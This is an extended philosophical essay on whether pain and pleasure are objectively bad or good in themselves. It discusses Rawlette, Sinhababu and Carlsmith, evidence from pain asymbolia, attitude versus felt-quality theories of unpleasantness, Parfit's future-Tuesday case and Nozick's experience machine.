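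Only Sinhababu needs the premise that everyone's other sources of belief about what is good are unreliable, but it lets him reach a much stronger conclusion than Nagel or Rachels. If he is right, pleasure and displeasure are the only things we can know to be good or bad in themselves, though he doubts other values rather than denying them outright. His argument would then support both halves of objective subjectivism.

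### Is it an open question?

G. E. Moore thought that no definition like Rawlette's could be correct. He argued that whichever descriptive property we pick, it remains an open question whether things that have it are good. "Is pleasure pleasant?" has an obvious answer, but "Is pleasure good?" doesn't seem to. Allan Gibbard similarly argues that if "pleasant" and "good" meant the same, "Not all that is pleasant is good" would be as incoherent as "Not all that is pleasant is pleasant".

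Rawlette replies that her definition concerns only *intrinsic* goodness. A pleasant cigarette may be bad because of what it leads to, and pleasure at someone's misfortune may be a sign of a nasty character, so "Not all that is pleasant is good" can be coherent and true in many ways. But she thinks it is incoherent to say "Unpleasant feelings are intrinsically good in every way". If someone said this seriously, we would wonder whether he was talking about the same feelings.

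We probably would, but a nihilist wouldn't say that agony is good in every way. She thinks it is neither good nor bad, and would say something like "The woman's pain is agonizing, and nothing about it gives anyone a reason to stop it." This is shocking, but most listeners would probably think that the speaker was callous or badly mistaken, not that she had failed to learn what "agonizing" means.

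That doesn't refute Rawlette, because competent speakers can miss a correct definition. But she needs some other evidence for hers, and she offers her account of where the concept comes from. Suppose people do first learn what badness is by being in pain. A child may also learn what three is by counting fingers, but "three" doesn't mean fingers, and she can soon apply it to days and wishes. Likewise, people apply "bad" to broken promises and unjust laws. Rawlette has to treat this as a mistake or as an indirect way of talking about pleasure and pain.

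Sinhababu avoids the problem by accepting Moore's conclusion. He compares goodness and pleasure to water and H₂O, which are the same stuff even though nobody could discover this by thinking about the word "water". But someone can know that there is water in her glass without knowing that there is H₂O in it. Sinhababu recognizes that, in the same way, a person might introspect her pleasure perfectly and never learn that it is good, even if goodness is identical with pleasure.

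So he adds a theory of moral concepts, on which good states of affairs are those that hope and delight accurately represent, and bad ones are those that horror and sorrow accurately represent. Feelings represent things by sharing their pleasantness or unpleasantness. Similarly, someone who feels sad on seeing a sad friend is right about how the friend feels. Since sorrow is unpleasant, it accurately represents the woman's pain, and so the pain is bad. Sinhababu only sketches this theory, saying that a defence of it would exhaust his readers' patience. But he needs it to answer someone who notices by introspection that pain is unpleasant and asks what that has to do with morality.

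### From "feels bad" to "ought to be stopped"

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) raises that question as an objection to the whole strategy. He grants its defenders that pleasure and pain have distinctive feels, that people know these feels in some uniquely direct way, and that they are unusually convinced that pain is bad. But he denies that the direct knowledge supports the conviction.

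Carlsmith imagines a conversation between one of these hedonists and a nihilist. They talk about pleasure, but the same exchange works for pain. The nihilist agrees that pain feels bad, and that the woman on the floor can't be wrong about how it feels. The hedonist infers that she can't be wrong that it *is* bad. The nihilist replies that "feels bad" only described what the experience is like, and that someone can know this directly without knowing that the experience ought to be stopped. Carlsmith thinks that if the inference looks compelling, it is partly because "bad" is used in two senses.

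Suppose first that goodness and badness are something over and above the natural world. Carlsmith counts experiences as part of the natural world, even if they aren't physical, because they belong to what *is* and not to what ought to be. Goodness of this kind doesn't cause anything. So if it had belonged to eating bricks instead of pleasure, he says, everyone would still have had the same experiences and made the same judgements about what is good. It is hard to see how such judgements could amount to knowledge.

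A hedonist could insist that introspection reveals not only how pain feels but also the further fact that it is bad. But this is a much stronger claim than that people know what their own experiences are like, and Carlsmith can find no argument from the weaker claim to the stronger one. If hedonists can claim an ability to detect such facts, so can other people. Carlsmith describes a man called Wendell who sees his neighbour drug a physicist and shut her away in a more pleasant life that she had firmly refused. Wendell has a strong intuition that this is wrong because she said no, however much pleasure it produces. The hedonist needs to explain why people can detect the badness of pain by introspection but Wendell can't detect a wrong by intuition.

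Alternatively, we could say, as Rawlette does, that badness is just the feeling itself. Then the woman does know the badness of her pain directly, but only in the sense that she knows directly how the pain feels. The argument now depends on the definition of badness, and nobody knows by direct acquaintance that a definition is true. Carlsmith also finds Rawlette's account of how people acquire the concept too specific to check by introspection.

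Rawlette could answer that Carlsmith has assumed what she denies, which is that one can describe an experience completely and leave open whether it ought to be stopped. Her scientist, trying to list all the experience's qualities, finds that the list can't be completed while that question is left open. This answer has some force, because the woman doesn't seem to notice a sensation and then separately find that it calls for relief.

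Rawlette reports some medical evidence that pain and the urge to do something about it go together. Leprosy destroys the sense of pain in the hands and feet, so patients injure themselves without noticing. Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks with pressure sensors to warn them. The patients received the warnings but kept doing things that could make them lose a finger or a toe. A colleague concluded that the signal would have to hurt. Brand's team then built a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and the patients turned the system off.

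The story shows that pain moves people in a way that mere information often doesn't. It also shows that being moved to do something isn't the same as having a reason to do it. The patients had good reason to keep using the device that would have saved their fingers, but the pain moved them to disable it. A craving for a cigarette also inherently moves people to act, and few people think this justifies smoking. So Rawlette can't rely on pain's power to motivate. She needs the woman to find something in her pain that *warrants* getting rid of it, and introspective reports differ on whether it is there. Nagel says he finds it, while Korsgaard says there is only a very strong impulse.

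Carlsmith suspects that if badness is just a feeling, there may be nothing left to argue about. Rawlette and the nihilist agree that agony exists and on what it is like, but differ over whether to call it "bad". R. M. Hare likewise called the whole dispute over moral realism purely verbal. In her dissertation, Hewitt replied that people who think something beyond their moral judgements makes those judgements correct or incorrect are under pressure to correct their bias towards themselves, and that antirealists don't feel the same pressure. If she is right, people's beliefs about moral realism matter, which is a reason to hope that realism is true but isn't evidence that it is.

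### Would such a property be too strange?

J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be unlike anything else we know of, and that nobody could detect them without an extra mental faculty "utterly different from our ordinary ways of knowing everything else". Rachels thinks this complaint might be fair if pains were bad because of their relation to some Platonic form, an ideal object outside space and time. But if pains are bad because of how they feel, the woman can detect their badness with the same faculty by which she feels them.

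Dualists, who think experiences are not physical, can say that the badness of pain belongs to something physics doesn't describe anyway. Rachels thinks physicalists are not much worse off. They will have trouble explaining why certain brain events are bad, but they already have trouble explaining why those events feel awful, and he regards these as the same problem. He quotes Nagel's remark that someone who believes only in what the best causal theory requires is assuming that there are no irreducibly normative truths.

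The two problems are the same only if explaining why the pain feels awful would also explain why it ought to be stopped, and the nihilist disputes that. Rachels's reply works well against the complaint about a special faculty, since nobody thinks noticing agony takes one, but it doesn't help with the gap Carlsmith points to.

Carlsmith himself takes one version of the comparison with consciousness seriously. People who think consciousness is something beyond the physical world have trouble explaining why anyone says "I am conscious", since physical causes seem to account for every movement of the speaker's mouth. Most of them still believe that they say it because it is true. If that is possible, perhaps people can also say "pain is bad" because pain is bad. Carlsmith calls this the mystery view and finds it more attractive than hedonism based on introspection. But it gives pain no special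 position, since the same unknown explanation might also apply to mathematics and Wendell's intuition.

### Would evolution have made us think so anyway?

Natural selection presumably made injuries hurt because animals that avoid injuries leave more offspring. The same process may well have led humans to believe that pain is bad, in which case they would believe it even if it were false. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce make this kind of argument against objective morality in general. They hold that evolution shaped our moral beliefs independently of any objective moral truth, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs were true.

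Sinhababu answers that evolution gave humans a generally reliable ability to introspect, because animals that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed false beliefs about their surroundings and died young. As a by-product, humans can learn by introspecting that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Beliefs about loyalty, purity or revenge don't come from a similarly reliable process. Sinhababu can therefore use a targeted debunking argument, of the kind Guy Kahane has considered, against his rivals without undermining his own view.

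But the by-product theory shows only that people can reliably tell what pain feels like. For it to show that they can also reliably tell that pain is *bad*, introspection must detect badness too. Either Rawlette's definition or Sinhababu's theory of moral feelings would guarantee that it does. Without one of them, the belief that the woman's pain ought to be stopped looks as vulnerable to Street's and Joyce's arguments as the belief that one ought to favour one's relatives.

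A similar difficulty affects Sinhababu's argument from disagreement. He says that guilt or disgust has misled people who think some pleasures are bad. This is quite plausible for someone who was brought up to be ashamed of sex, but less plausible for Korsgaard or Street, who have presumably had headaches as bad as Nagel's and still deny that the badness is independent of our attitudes. Sinhababu could reply that their theories distort what they find, but they could say the same about him.

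### A reason for the sufferer or a reason for everyone?

An egoist can accept that the woman has a reason to end her pain, whatever she thinks of it, and still deny that the ambulance driver has any reason to help her apart from his wages and his sympathy. On the egoist's view, each person's pain is objectively bad *for that person* and gives nobody else a reason to end it. Philosophers would say that the egoist takes pain to provide only agent-relative reasons, which depend on who the agent is, rather than agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for anyone.

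Rachels recognizes that his argument from the experience of pain leaves open the possibility that only he has a basic reason to promote his own pleasure, or that others have a weaker one. He rejects both views, concluding that he has just as much basic reason to promote another person's pleasure as his own. He needs a separate argument for this because he calls a thing intrinsically good only if every creature has a reason to bring it about, and nobody can learn merely by being in pain that every creature has a reason to prevent it.

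Sinhababu thinks introspection leads away from egoism, because if the driver had an experience exactly like the woman's, it would have the same intrinsic properties. Someone who recognizes that her own experience of yellow is bright must think that the same experience would be bright in another person too. The same goes for the badness of pain. An egoist can accept all this and agree that the driver's pain would be as bad for the driver as the woman's is for her, while denying that someone else's pain is bad for him.

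In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu starts from the premise that something is good if and only if it should please every possible moral perceiver. That would exclude egoism, but an egoist who accepted this as the meaning of "good" would deny that his own pleasure was good in that sense and go on pursuing it.

Rawlette gives three arguments of her own. The first starts from how pain feels. When she is in pain, she feels that its badness is a reason for others to act as well as her, and that anyone who could help ought to do so, other things being equal. She assumes that other people's pain is like this too. An egoist will reply that people in pain naturally want help from whoever is near and easily mistake a strong wish for a claim on others. People who are jealous or furious also feel that everyone else ought to side with them.

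She then points out that the felt quality of badness doesn't refer to any action or agent. Babies feel pain long before they understand what it is to act for a goal. Pain becomes relevant to action only when people learn that actions can cause and prevent it, and a stranger's actions can do this just as the sufferer's can. This undermines the idea that pain, as felt, is a reason for one particular person. But it doesn't show that pain is a reason for everybody, since a quality that doesn't refer to any agent might not give anyone a reason.

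Rawlette's best argument is about personal identity. The egoist believes that the woman has a special reason today to prevent her own pain next year. Rawlette favours the reductionist view that there is no separate self, and that the woman will be the same person next year only in that her experiences, desires and beliefs are continuous with today's. It is hard to see why that continuity should determine whose pain counts. Next year's pain will hurt just as much whether or not the sufferer remembers today. If the woman has a reason to prevent it even if she won't remember today, the fact that a pain will be someone else's doesn't seem a good enough reason to ignore it.

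The egoist could reject reductionism and hold that a person is something more than the web. Or he could adopt a form of egoism that Carlsmith mentions in a note to his essay, on which each momentary stage of a person should aim only at its own pleasure. Carlsmith observes that reductionism about identity threatens this form less. But it implies that a woman who feels fine today has no reason to drink more water to avoid a kidney stone next month, because a different stage of her will have the pain. Nobody lives like this, and an egoist who recommended it would give up the prudence that made egoism attractive.

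Egoism therefore seems hard to maintain. Anyone who grants that the woman has a reason to prevent her future pain, whatever she wants, will struggle to explain why the driver has none, although the driver's reason might be weaker than hers. The argument that a sufferer's pain gives other people reasons to act seems stronger than the argument that the way pain feels gives the sufferer a reason. For the latter, Rawlette relies on a disputed definition and Sinhababu on an undefended theory of moral feelings.

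Someone could still accept that the woman has such a reason because it seems obvious that she does. This isn't unreasonable, and few moral claims seem more obvious. But they would then be trusting a moral intuition, so they couldn't dismiss Wendell's intuition merely because he didn't get it by introspection. They could say that theirs is stronger, or that his is better explained by the harm that kidnappers usually do, but they would have to argue for that case by case and might lose some of the cases. So the easiest way to defend the claim that suffering is objectively bad makes it harder to defend the claim that nothing except experience is good or bad in itself.

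## Pain that is felt but not minded: does the badness lie in the feeling or in the dislike?

In 1928 the psychiatrists Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who seemed to feel pain without minding it. When they pricked her left hand and asked if it had hurt, she said that it had, but that she didn't know what it really was and maybe her heart was hurting. Another of their notes describes a patient who laughed contentedly, said "oh hurts, that hurts", and stretched the pricked hand further towards the examiner. They named the condition pain asymbolia. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) explains that neurologists already used "asymbolia" for a patient's failure to connect a word or a sensation with its meaning.

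Such patients are a challenge to objective subjectivism, which holds that an experience is good or bad because of its own nature. Rawlette, for example, thinks that the badness of pain is part of how it feels. But if someone can feel pain and not be bothered, perhaps the pain of a kidney stone is bad only because the sufferer hates it. Exactly the same feeling would then not be bad for someone who didn't hate it.

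### What the doctors observed

Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues published the most thorough study of pain asymbolia in 1988. They tested six stroke patients, after excluding anyone who was confused, had dementia or a psychiatric history, or could not perceive pain. The tests included painful heat, pinpricks, squeezing of the Achilles tendons and the threat of needles to the eyes, according to Griffith and Kind (2023) in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*. None of the patients groaned or got angry, some laughed, and some were remarkably courteous to the examiners. Yet their hearts sped up and they sweated as other people would, according to Bain (2014) in *Pains that Don’t Hurt*.

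The researchers also asked three of the six patients to say when a stimulus became painful and when it became intolerable. On average, the patients called it painful at 5.1 milliamperes and five healthy people did so at 3.9, a difference Berthier's team did not treat as significant. The patients' endurance, a measure of the gap between painful and intolerable, was more than 600 per cent greater. Averages from eight people are very rough, but the patients apparently knew when a stimulus had become painful and could put up with far more of it.

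It is less clear that they felt pain. Griffith and Kind show that patients with this diagnosis contradict each other. Two of the patients Rubins and Friedman examined in 1948 said repeatedly that a pinprick didn't hurt, even when it drew blood. Two of Schilder and Stengel's later patients remembered the doctors inflicting pain but said they had not felt it. Many patients also had trouble understanding speech, which makes it hard to know what they meant by "hurts". Griffith and Kind conclude that philosophers should stop using the condition as evidence about pain.

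Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some patients without a language disorder did describe what they felt as pain. They suggest that patients who never did so were insensitive to pain and had been misdiagnosed. This is reasonable, but if doctors diagnose asymbolia only in people who report pain, then asymbolics report pain by definition. The argument has to rest on a few clear reports among the roughly 30 cases that *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts in the medical literature.

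Brain scans have not helped much. All six of Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, a region of cortex folded deep within each side of the brain, but the damage often extended into neighbouring areas. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that no later study had reproduced the finding. Its patient had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with other regions linked to emotion, but pain still affected him emotionally. So it is doubtful that insula damage causes asymbolia, though Berthier's patients may well have had the condition for some other reason.

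People on morphine describe something similar. Duval and Klein say that for a while after a dose, patients often report that the pain is still there but no longer moves them. Emergency room staff apparently hear this a lot. But the evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who are, as Duval and Klein put it, "very, very high on morphine".

Surgeons have also performed lobotomies, operations on the frontal lobes of the brain, to treat chronic pain. Bain reports that patients said afterwards that they still felt the pain but no longer minded it. Unlike Berthier's patients, they still winced and pulled away when something new hurt them. Bain thinks the operation probably made them less anxious about their pain and its causes without making it any less unpleasant. If so, "I don't mind it" meant something like "I don't worry about it", and they may still have disliked the sensation whenever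 they attended to it.

### What have the patients lost?

The philosopher Nikola Grahek brought asymbolia to philosophers' attention. He thought that ordinary pain has several components, which usually but not always occur together. One is a sensation of where and how strongly something is happening to the body. Another makes the experience unpleasant and moves the person to do something about it. Grahek concluded that asymbolics have the sensation without the unpleasantness, and that such a sensation cannot move the mind or body to respond.

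Colin Klein objects that this explains too little. Asymbolics also ignore dangers that don't hurt. One man recognized the horn of a lorry bearing down on him and did nothing, and one woman jammed objects into her own eyelids. People who can't feel pain still try to avoid injury, so a missing component of pain wouldn't explain this behavior. In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein proposes that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. He thinks a pain is a kind of command to protect part of the body, such as "Keep your weight off that ankle!" An asymbolic receives the command the way someone might hear a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" without realizing that the shout is meant for him.

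Bain agrees that asymbolics don't care about their bodies, but he doubts that this alone explains why they don't pull away. He takes Klein to be saying that the pain is still unpleasant and merely fails to motivate. But someone who didn't care about his hand could still want to stop an awful feeling in it, and asymbolics don't report an awful feeling. Bain proposes that pain is unpleasant when it presents damage to one's body as *bad*, and that damage can seem bad in this way only to someone who cares about her body. Similarly, if two people watch a rock fall towards a vase, only the one who cares about the vase will be afraid for it. The asymbolic feels that something is damaging his hand, but the damage doesn't seem bad to him, so the feeling isn't unpleasant.

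If Grahek or Bain is right, the patients have the sensation we call pain, but it isn't unpleasant. That does not threaten Rawlette's view, because she can say that the badness belongs to the unpleasantness. Klein's account, as Bain reads it, would be harder for Rawlette to accommodate, because it implies that someone could have a thoroughly unpleasant experience and be indifferent to it. (Griffith and Kind describe Klein's later work as treating the hurt as a negative reaction to the command, so an asymbolic patient who doesn't react has no hurt either.) But the patients say that the pain doesn't bother them, and nothing in the reports requires us to suppose that it is still unpleasant.

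We therefore have to ask the question about badness again, this time about unpleasantness instead of pain. Felt-quality theorists think unpleasantness is itself a way of feeling. Attitude theorists think an experience is unpleasant because the person dislikes it, or wants it to stop, while having it. Both could describe a person with pain asymbolia as someone whose pain has lost its unpleasantness.

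### Do all pleasures feel alike?

Felt-quality theorists face a difficulty that is easier to see with pleasures than with pains. Lying in a warm bath, getting a joke and finishing a difficult proof can all be pleasant, but they don't seem to have any feeling in common. Barlassina, in *Valence*, jokes about how different the pleasure of smelling flowers is from the pleasure of an orgasm.

Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, argues that philosophers have too quickly given up on the idea that all pleasures share a feeling. He calls the way an experience feels good or bad its "hedonic tone", and he finds no clear evidence, from introspection or science, that pleasures don't have one in common. Some earlier writers, such as Karl Duncker, took the tone to be an aspect of other experiences, not an extra sensation alongside them. Loudness is an aspect of sounds in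 this way. A trumpet and a pneumatic drill are both loud although they sound nothing alike, and nobody expects to hear the loudness separately. Labukt also sees no reason why a feeling has to be located in the body, so the pleasure of finishing a proof could have a tone even if the mathematician can't say where she feels it.

Three scientific findings, which Barlassina takes from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, suggest that there is a common element. The same brain network is active in pleasures as different as sex and winning money. Paracetamol eases the distress of social rejection as well as physical pain. And people can weigh the pleasure of a meal against the pleasure of a book, which would be easy to explain if both were amounts of the same thing.

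These findings are evidence that pleasures have something in common, but they fit either theory. Attitude theorists also think pleasures have something in common, which is that people like or want them. On their view, the shared network could be what makes a person like things, paracetamol could weaken her dislikes, and she could choose between the meal and the book by how much she wants each.

Labukt's fallback is that if there is no single tone, we should conclude that there are several. Many pleasures may mix them, which would explain why the tones are so hard to pick out. He counts them all as kinds of pleasantness because they are all intrinsically good, whatever anyone prefers. This saves the felt-quality theory by building objective value into it. An objective subjectivist may well believe this, but she then can't offer "because it is pleasant" as an independent explanation of why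 an experience is good. A nihilist will deny that there are any pleasures in this sense.

### Defining pleasure by an attitude

Sidgwick looked for a feeling common to all pleasures and couldn't find one. *Sidgwick on Pleasure* (Shaver 2016) traces how he arrived at a definition of pleasure, starting from the idea that it is a feeling we act to prolong. Someone lying in a warm bath isn't trying to do anything, but she poses little problem for this idea because she would act if somebody threatened to drain the water. Tickling is a harder case. Most people try hard to make it stop, though it is hardly painful, so the strength of the urge is a poor measure of the displeasure.

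He then asked whether pleasure might be a simple quality like sweetness, but the only thing he could find in all pleasures was a relation to what is desirable. He proposed that pleasure is a feeling "at least implicitly apprehended as desirable" by the person having it, when it is considered merely as a feeling. By "desirable" he meant what ought to be desired, not what people happen to desire.

Sidgwick's contemporaries T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley complained that his definition of pleasure made "pleasure is good" an empty truth. Shaver thinks the complaint would be fair if Sidgwick had defined pleasure as feeling that *is* desirable, as he sometimes carelessly did. But on Sidgwick's considered view, pleasure is feeling that *appears* desirable, and the appearance can be false. Sidgwick mentions the Stoics, who could admit that pleasures seem desirable but insist that this is an illusion.

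Roger Crisp finds this definition odd because Sidgwick also treats pleasantness as a ground for judging one experience preferable to another. If the feeling is neutral until the person apprehends it as desirable, it is hard to see what she could base that judgement on. Crisp suspects that Sidgwick was at heart a felt-quality theorist. Shaver disagrees, and argues that the appearance of desirability itself gives some support for believing that pleasure is good, much as a stick's looking straight supports believing that it is straight. Nagel's remark that his headache seems bad, and not merely unpleasant, would be the same sort of evidence. That evidence is weaker if the headache would be neutral without the appearance, because the feeling then contains nothing for the appearance to be right about.

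Chris Heathwood, in a more recent theory, drops the idea of apprehending value. He holds, roughly, that a sensation is a pleasure if the person having it wants, for its own sake, to be having it at that moment. This easily explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, which Heathwood thinks felt-quality theorists can't do. On their view, as Shaver reports the objection, pleasure and pain seem to be just two different feelings, like the tastes of coffee and apples. A felt-quality theorist could answer that some qualities are opposed, as hot and cold are.

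Suppose a puritan notices how much he is enjoying his bath and wants, for no further reason, not to be having that sensation. If this desire is strong enough, Heathwood's theory seems to imply that the bath isn't pleasant, even though its pleasantness seems to be what he objects to. Heathwood might reply that the puritan really wants to avoid sin, and so doesn't want to be rid of the sensation for its own sake. That is probably true of most puritans, but not necessarily of all.

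### Do we dislike pain because it is bad?

Someone who takes a painkiller will usually say that she wants the pain to stop because it's bad. Kinakin (2024) starts from this explanation in *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge*. If the pain is bad only because she wants it to stop, she seems to have the explanation backwards. In *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, Kelley treats this as one of the main objections to his own view, which is that nothing is basically bad for a person capable of negative attitudes unless it is suitably connected to those attitudes.

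Attitude theorists can answer that many dislikes have no reason behind them. Derek Parfit hated the feeling of velvet, but he didn't think people who enjoyed it were making a mistake. He thought we have no reasons to like or dislike particular sensations, though once we dislike one intensely, we have a reason to avoid it. Perhaps pain differs from the feeling of velvet only in that almost everyone dislikes it.

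The example is plausible, and it would be strange to insist that velvet was bad for Parfit because he detected a quality that others missed. A felt-quality theorist can say instead that velvet felt different to him, with an unpleasant tone added to the same texture. But then she can't use his dislike as evidence that velvet feels bad in itself, and the same question would arise about pain if another species enjoyed having kidney stones.

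Suppose, then, that the badness comes from the dislike. This could happen in two ways. The first is that dislike *makes the sensation bad*, so that the throb itself is bad because the sufferer dislikes it. This is a preference theory restricted to what people want their present experiences to be like, and it gives up the claim that value is independent of attitudes. The restriction is also hard to defend. If disliking a throb for its own sake can make the throb bad, it isn't obvious why disliking a new road through the countryside for its own sake couldn't make the road bad. Without some further reason to limit the theory to experiences, the claim that only experiences have value is in danger too.

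The other possibility is that the whole state of feeling something and disliking it is bad. The dislike is then part of what is bad, as caring about one's friend is part of friendship in Hawkins's example, but nobody's attitude toward the whole state makes it bad. A penitent may be glad that she hates the pain of her hair shirt, because she thinks she deserves to suffer, but her gladness doesn't stop the combination of pain and hatred from being bad. Objective subjectivists can accept this as long as they are careful in saying that value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, because an experience can contain an attitude, and changing the attitude would change the experience.

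They still have to explain why the combination of feeling and dislike is bad. They can't say it is bad because the person isn't getting what she wants, since that is also true of a woman who wants the countryside left alone and doesn't know about the new road. The explanation has to be about what it is like to be in the combined state. This leads back to the idea that some experiences feel bad, except that the dislike is now part of what feels bad.

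### Dislikes that are felt

Several philosophers have defended mixed theories of this kind. Guy Kahane says that what he calls hedonic dislike is bad because of how it intrinsically feels. Elinor Mason suggests that taking pleasure in something is an attitude with its own feel, and that this feel is pleasure. Labukt thinks these are versions of the hedonic tone view, with the tone attached to an attitude. He seems to be right. If a dislike with no feel would be harmless, the feel is what matters, and the mixed theories mainly correct a mistake about where to find it. They do help explain the velvet case, though, because Parfit and someone who loves velvet could have the same sensation in their fingertips while their attitudes toward it felt different.

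Carruthers, like Bain, thinks an experience is unpleasant because it represents something as bad. Barlassina, who developed his own position with Max Khan Hayward, has two good objections. In the first, a kind doctor and a sadistic one look at the same terrible wound. Both see it as bad, he says, but only the kind doctor finds the sight unpleasant. In the second, someone who has eaten a hot pepper gulps milk to get rid of the burning feeling, although he knows his mouth isn't damaged. If the unpleasantness were only information about damage, it should bother him less once he knew the information was false.

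Painkillers raise a similar problem, since they often don't treat the injury. In *Why Take Painkillers?*, Bain (2017) defends the view that unpleasantness is bad in itself, and denies that his theory has trouble accommodating this. He can say that it is bad to have an experience in which one's body seems to be in a bad way, even if one's body is fine. But the badness of the experience is then distinct from the badness it presents. An objective subjectivist needs the experience itself to be bad, and it isn't obviously bad just because it represents something as bad, since a newspaper report of an earthquake represents something bad without being bad itself.

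Barlassina and Hayward propose that an unpleasant experience commands "Less of me!" and a pleasant one commands "More of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. On this view, the kind doctor's experience of the wound contains the first command, while the sadist's contains the second. The man with the burning mouth drinks milk because he expects it to lessen the experience, as the command requires. Barlassina thinks this also explains moods. Someone can wake up miserable about nothing in particular, but the misery still commands its own reduction.

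This proposal has an advantage for objective subjectivists because the aversion belongs to the experience, not to the person's judgment of it. A penitent can't cancel her pain's command by welcoming the pain. But the proposal doesn't explain why anyone ought to obey the command. A sign reading "Remove this sign" gives nobody a reason to take it down. The command in a pain is supposed to differ from the sign because it is felt, so the feeling again has to account for the badness. Barlassina admits he is puzzled about why animals evolved such commands, when they could have evolved to get hungry or thirsty without anything feeling bad.

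Heathwood explains pleasure in terms of desire, but Declan Smithies has recently proposed the reverse, explaining desire in terms of pleasure and displeasure. Both explanations can't be correct, because together they would be circular. If Smithies is right, attitudes matter to how well someone's life goes because they are fundamentally ways of feeling good or bad about things. This account of desire would suit an objective subjectivist very well, because it would make preference theories depend on the very feelings that she thinks are valuable.

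However, Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, draws a different conclusion from the same starting point. He imagines three violinists playing at a party, none of whom finds out whether the guests are listening. Newbie is thrilled by the idea of having an audience, Diva takes one for granted and would hate to be ignored, and Paycheck doesn't care. Pallies thinks that being listened to is very good for Newbie but makes little difference to Diva, while being ignored is very bad for Diva but makes little difference to Newbie. He explains the difference by what each is disposed to take pleasure or displeasure in. But on his view the guests' attention is itself good for Newbie, apart from any pleasure she feels. So even someone who thinks that every attitude that matters consists of pleasure or displeasure can hold that things outside experience are good for people. Objective subjectivists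 have to say that only Newbie's delight is good for her, and Smithies's theory of desire doesn't show that they're right.

### Agony on a future Tuesday

The attitudes discussed so far are ones that a person has *while* she is in pain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a man who has a peculiar attitude to pain before it happens. He cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about those that will happen on a Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he suffers as much as anyone would and cares about it just as much. He has no false beliefs about this. He knows that the agony will be dreadful, that he will be the one in it, and that there is nothing special about Tuesdays.

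Parfit concluded that the man is irrational, because a pain is no less worth caring about if it falls on a Tuesday. His indifference is therefore mistaken, even though it doesn't depend on ignorance or bad logic. If Parfit is right, a person can have a reason to avoid future agony even if he has no desire that could provide that reason, and wouldn't have one after thinking clearly.

Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that if the man's attitudes really are consistent, he makes no mistake on Monday, because what a person has reason to do depends ultimately on their own evaluative attitudes. She argues that this is easier to accept once we imagine him in detail. He would have to book an operation for Tuesday without anaesthetic and feel no dread, knowing that he would soon be begging the surgeon to stop. If he were sensible, he would arrange on Monday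 for someone to hold him down. A human who claimed to be like this would almost certainly be confused, or would start to care as the surgeon picked up the knife. Our sense that the man is making a mistake may come from picturing someone like that instead of the consistent but very alien creature Parfit describes.

Street is right that the man can't be faulted for inconsistency. Preferring one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday isn't a contradiction, any more than it is for someone who plans to get up early and then doesn't want to. But the oddness of the example also limits her defence. If we can barely imagine the man, we shouldn't much trust a feeling that he is making no mistake, either.

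The example doesn't help to decide between felt-quality and attitude theories of unpleasantness. On Tuesday the man both feels terrible and hates it, so both theories imply that he is in a very unpleasant state. An attitude theorist can side with Parfit, who was one himself, and say that the hatred the man will feel on Tuesday gives him a reason on Monday to choose the milder pain. Parfit and Street disagree about whether Tuesday's suffering can count against Monday's choice even if nothing the man cares about on Monday makes it count. Objective subjectivists have to agree with Parfit, because they think the suffering makes the choice worse whatever the chooser thinks of it.

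The example is more useful if the man develops asymbolia every Monday at midnight and recovers a day later. He knows that on Tuesday he will feel the knife and laugh, and that the wound will have healed by the time he recovers. His indifference on Monday then seems sensible. If that is right, the original choice looked terrible because the pain was going to be unpleasant to him when it came, not because of the pain sensation itself. A felt-quality theorist will say that the asymbolia removes an awful feeling, and an attitude theorist will say that it removes a dislike. To decide between them, we would need someone whose pain on Tuesdays felt exactly as awful as before but who didn't dislike it at all, and it is far from clear that Schilder and Stengel, or anyone since, have met such a person.

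## A life inside a perfect simulation: does anything beyond experience make a life better?

Robert Nozick's experience machine, first described in 1974, is the best-known objection to the claim that lives which feel exactly alike are equally good for the people living them. The machine stimulates people's brains while they float in a tank, and it can give them any experience they want. Someone inside could feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend and never suspect that she wasn't. In the version that Bramble considers the clearest (*The Experience Machine*, 2016), she would enter for the rest of her life and forget having done so. Other people could have machines too, so she wouldn't need to stay outside to help them.

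Nozick argued that if only the feel of a life mattered, entering the experience machine would give a person a life at least as good as any other possible life. He expected most readers to think it wouldn't, and concluded that contact with reality also matters.

Derek Parfit's example of a stranger seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines meeting someone who seems to have a fatal disease. Parfit feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. On the simplest preference theory, which counts everything a person wants, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

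An objective subjectivist can accept Parfit's verdict, because the recovery makes no difference to his experience, but she has to reject Nozick's. Preference theorists seem to be in the opposite position. Most people want real friends and real achievements, and the machine provides only the appearance of them. But some people would gladly enter, and if they have no desire for anything real, a preference theorist must say that the machine is best for them. Bramble thinks most of us would feel that these people were making a mistake. Nozick himself said that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it.

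### Where the two theories disagree

In ordinary life, objective subjectivists and preference theorists usually give the same advice, because people want to feel well and tend to feel better when they get what they want. Parfit's stranger is an exception, but a preference theorist can handle the case by counting only desires about the person's own life, which excludes Parfit's desire about the stranger's health. Parfit goes on to consider this restriction.

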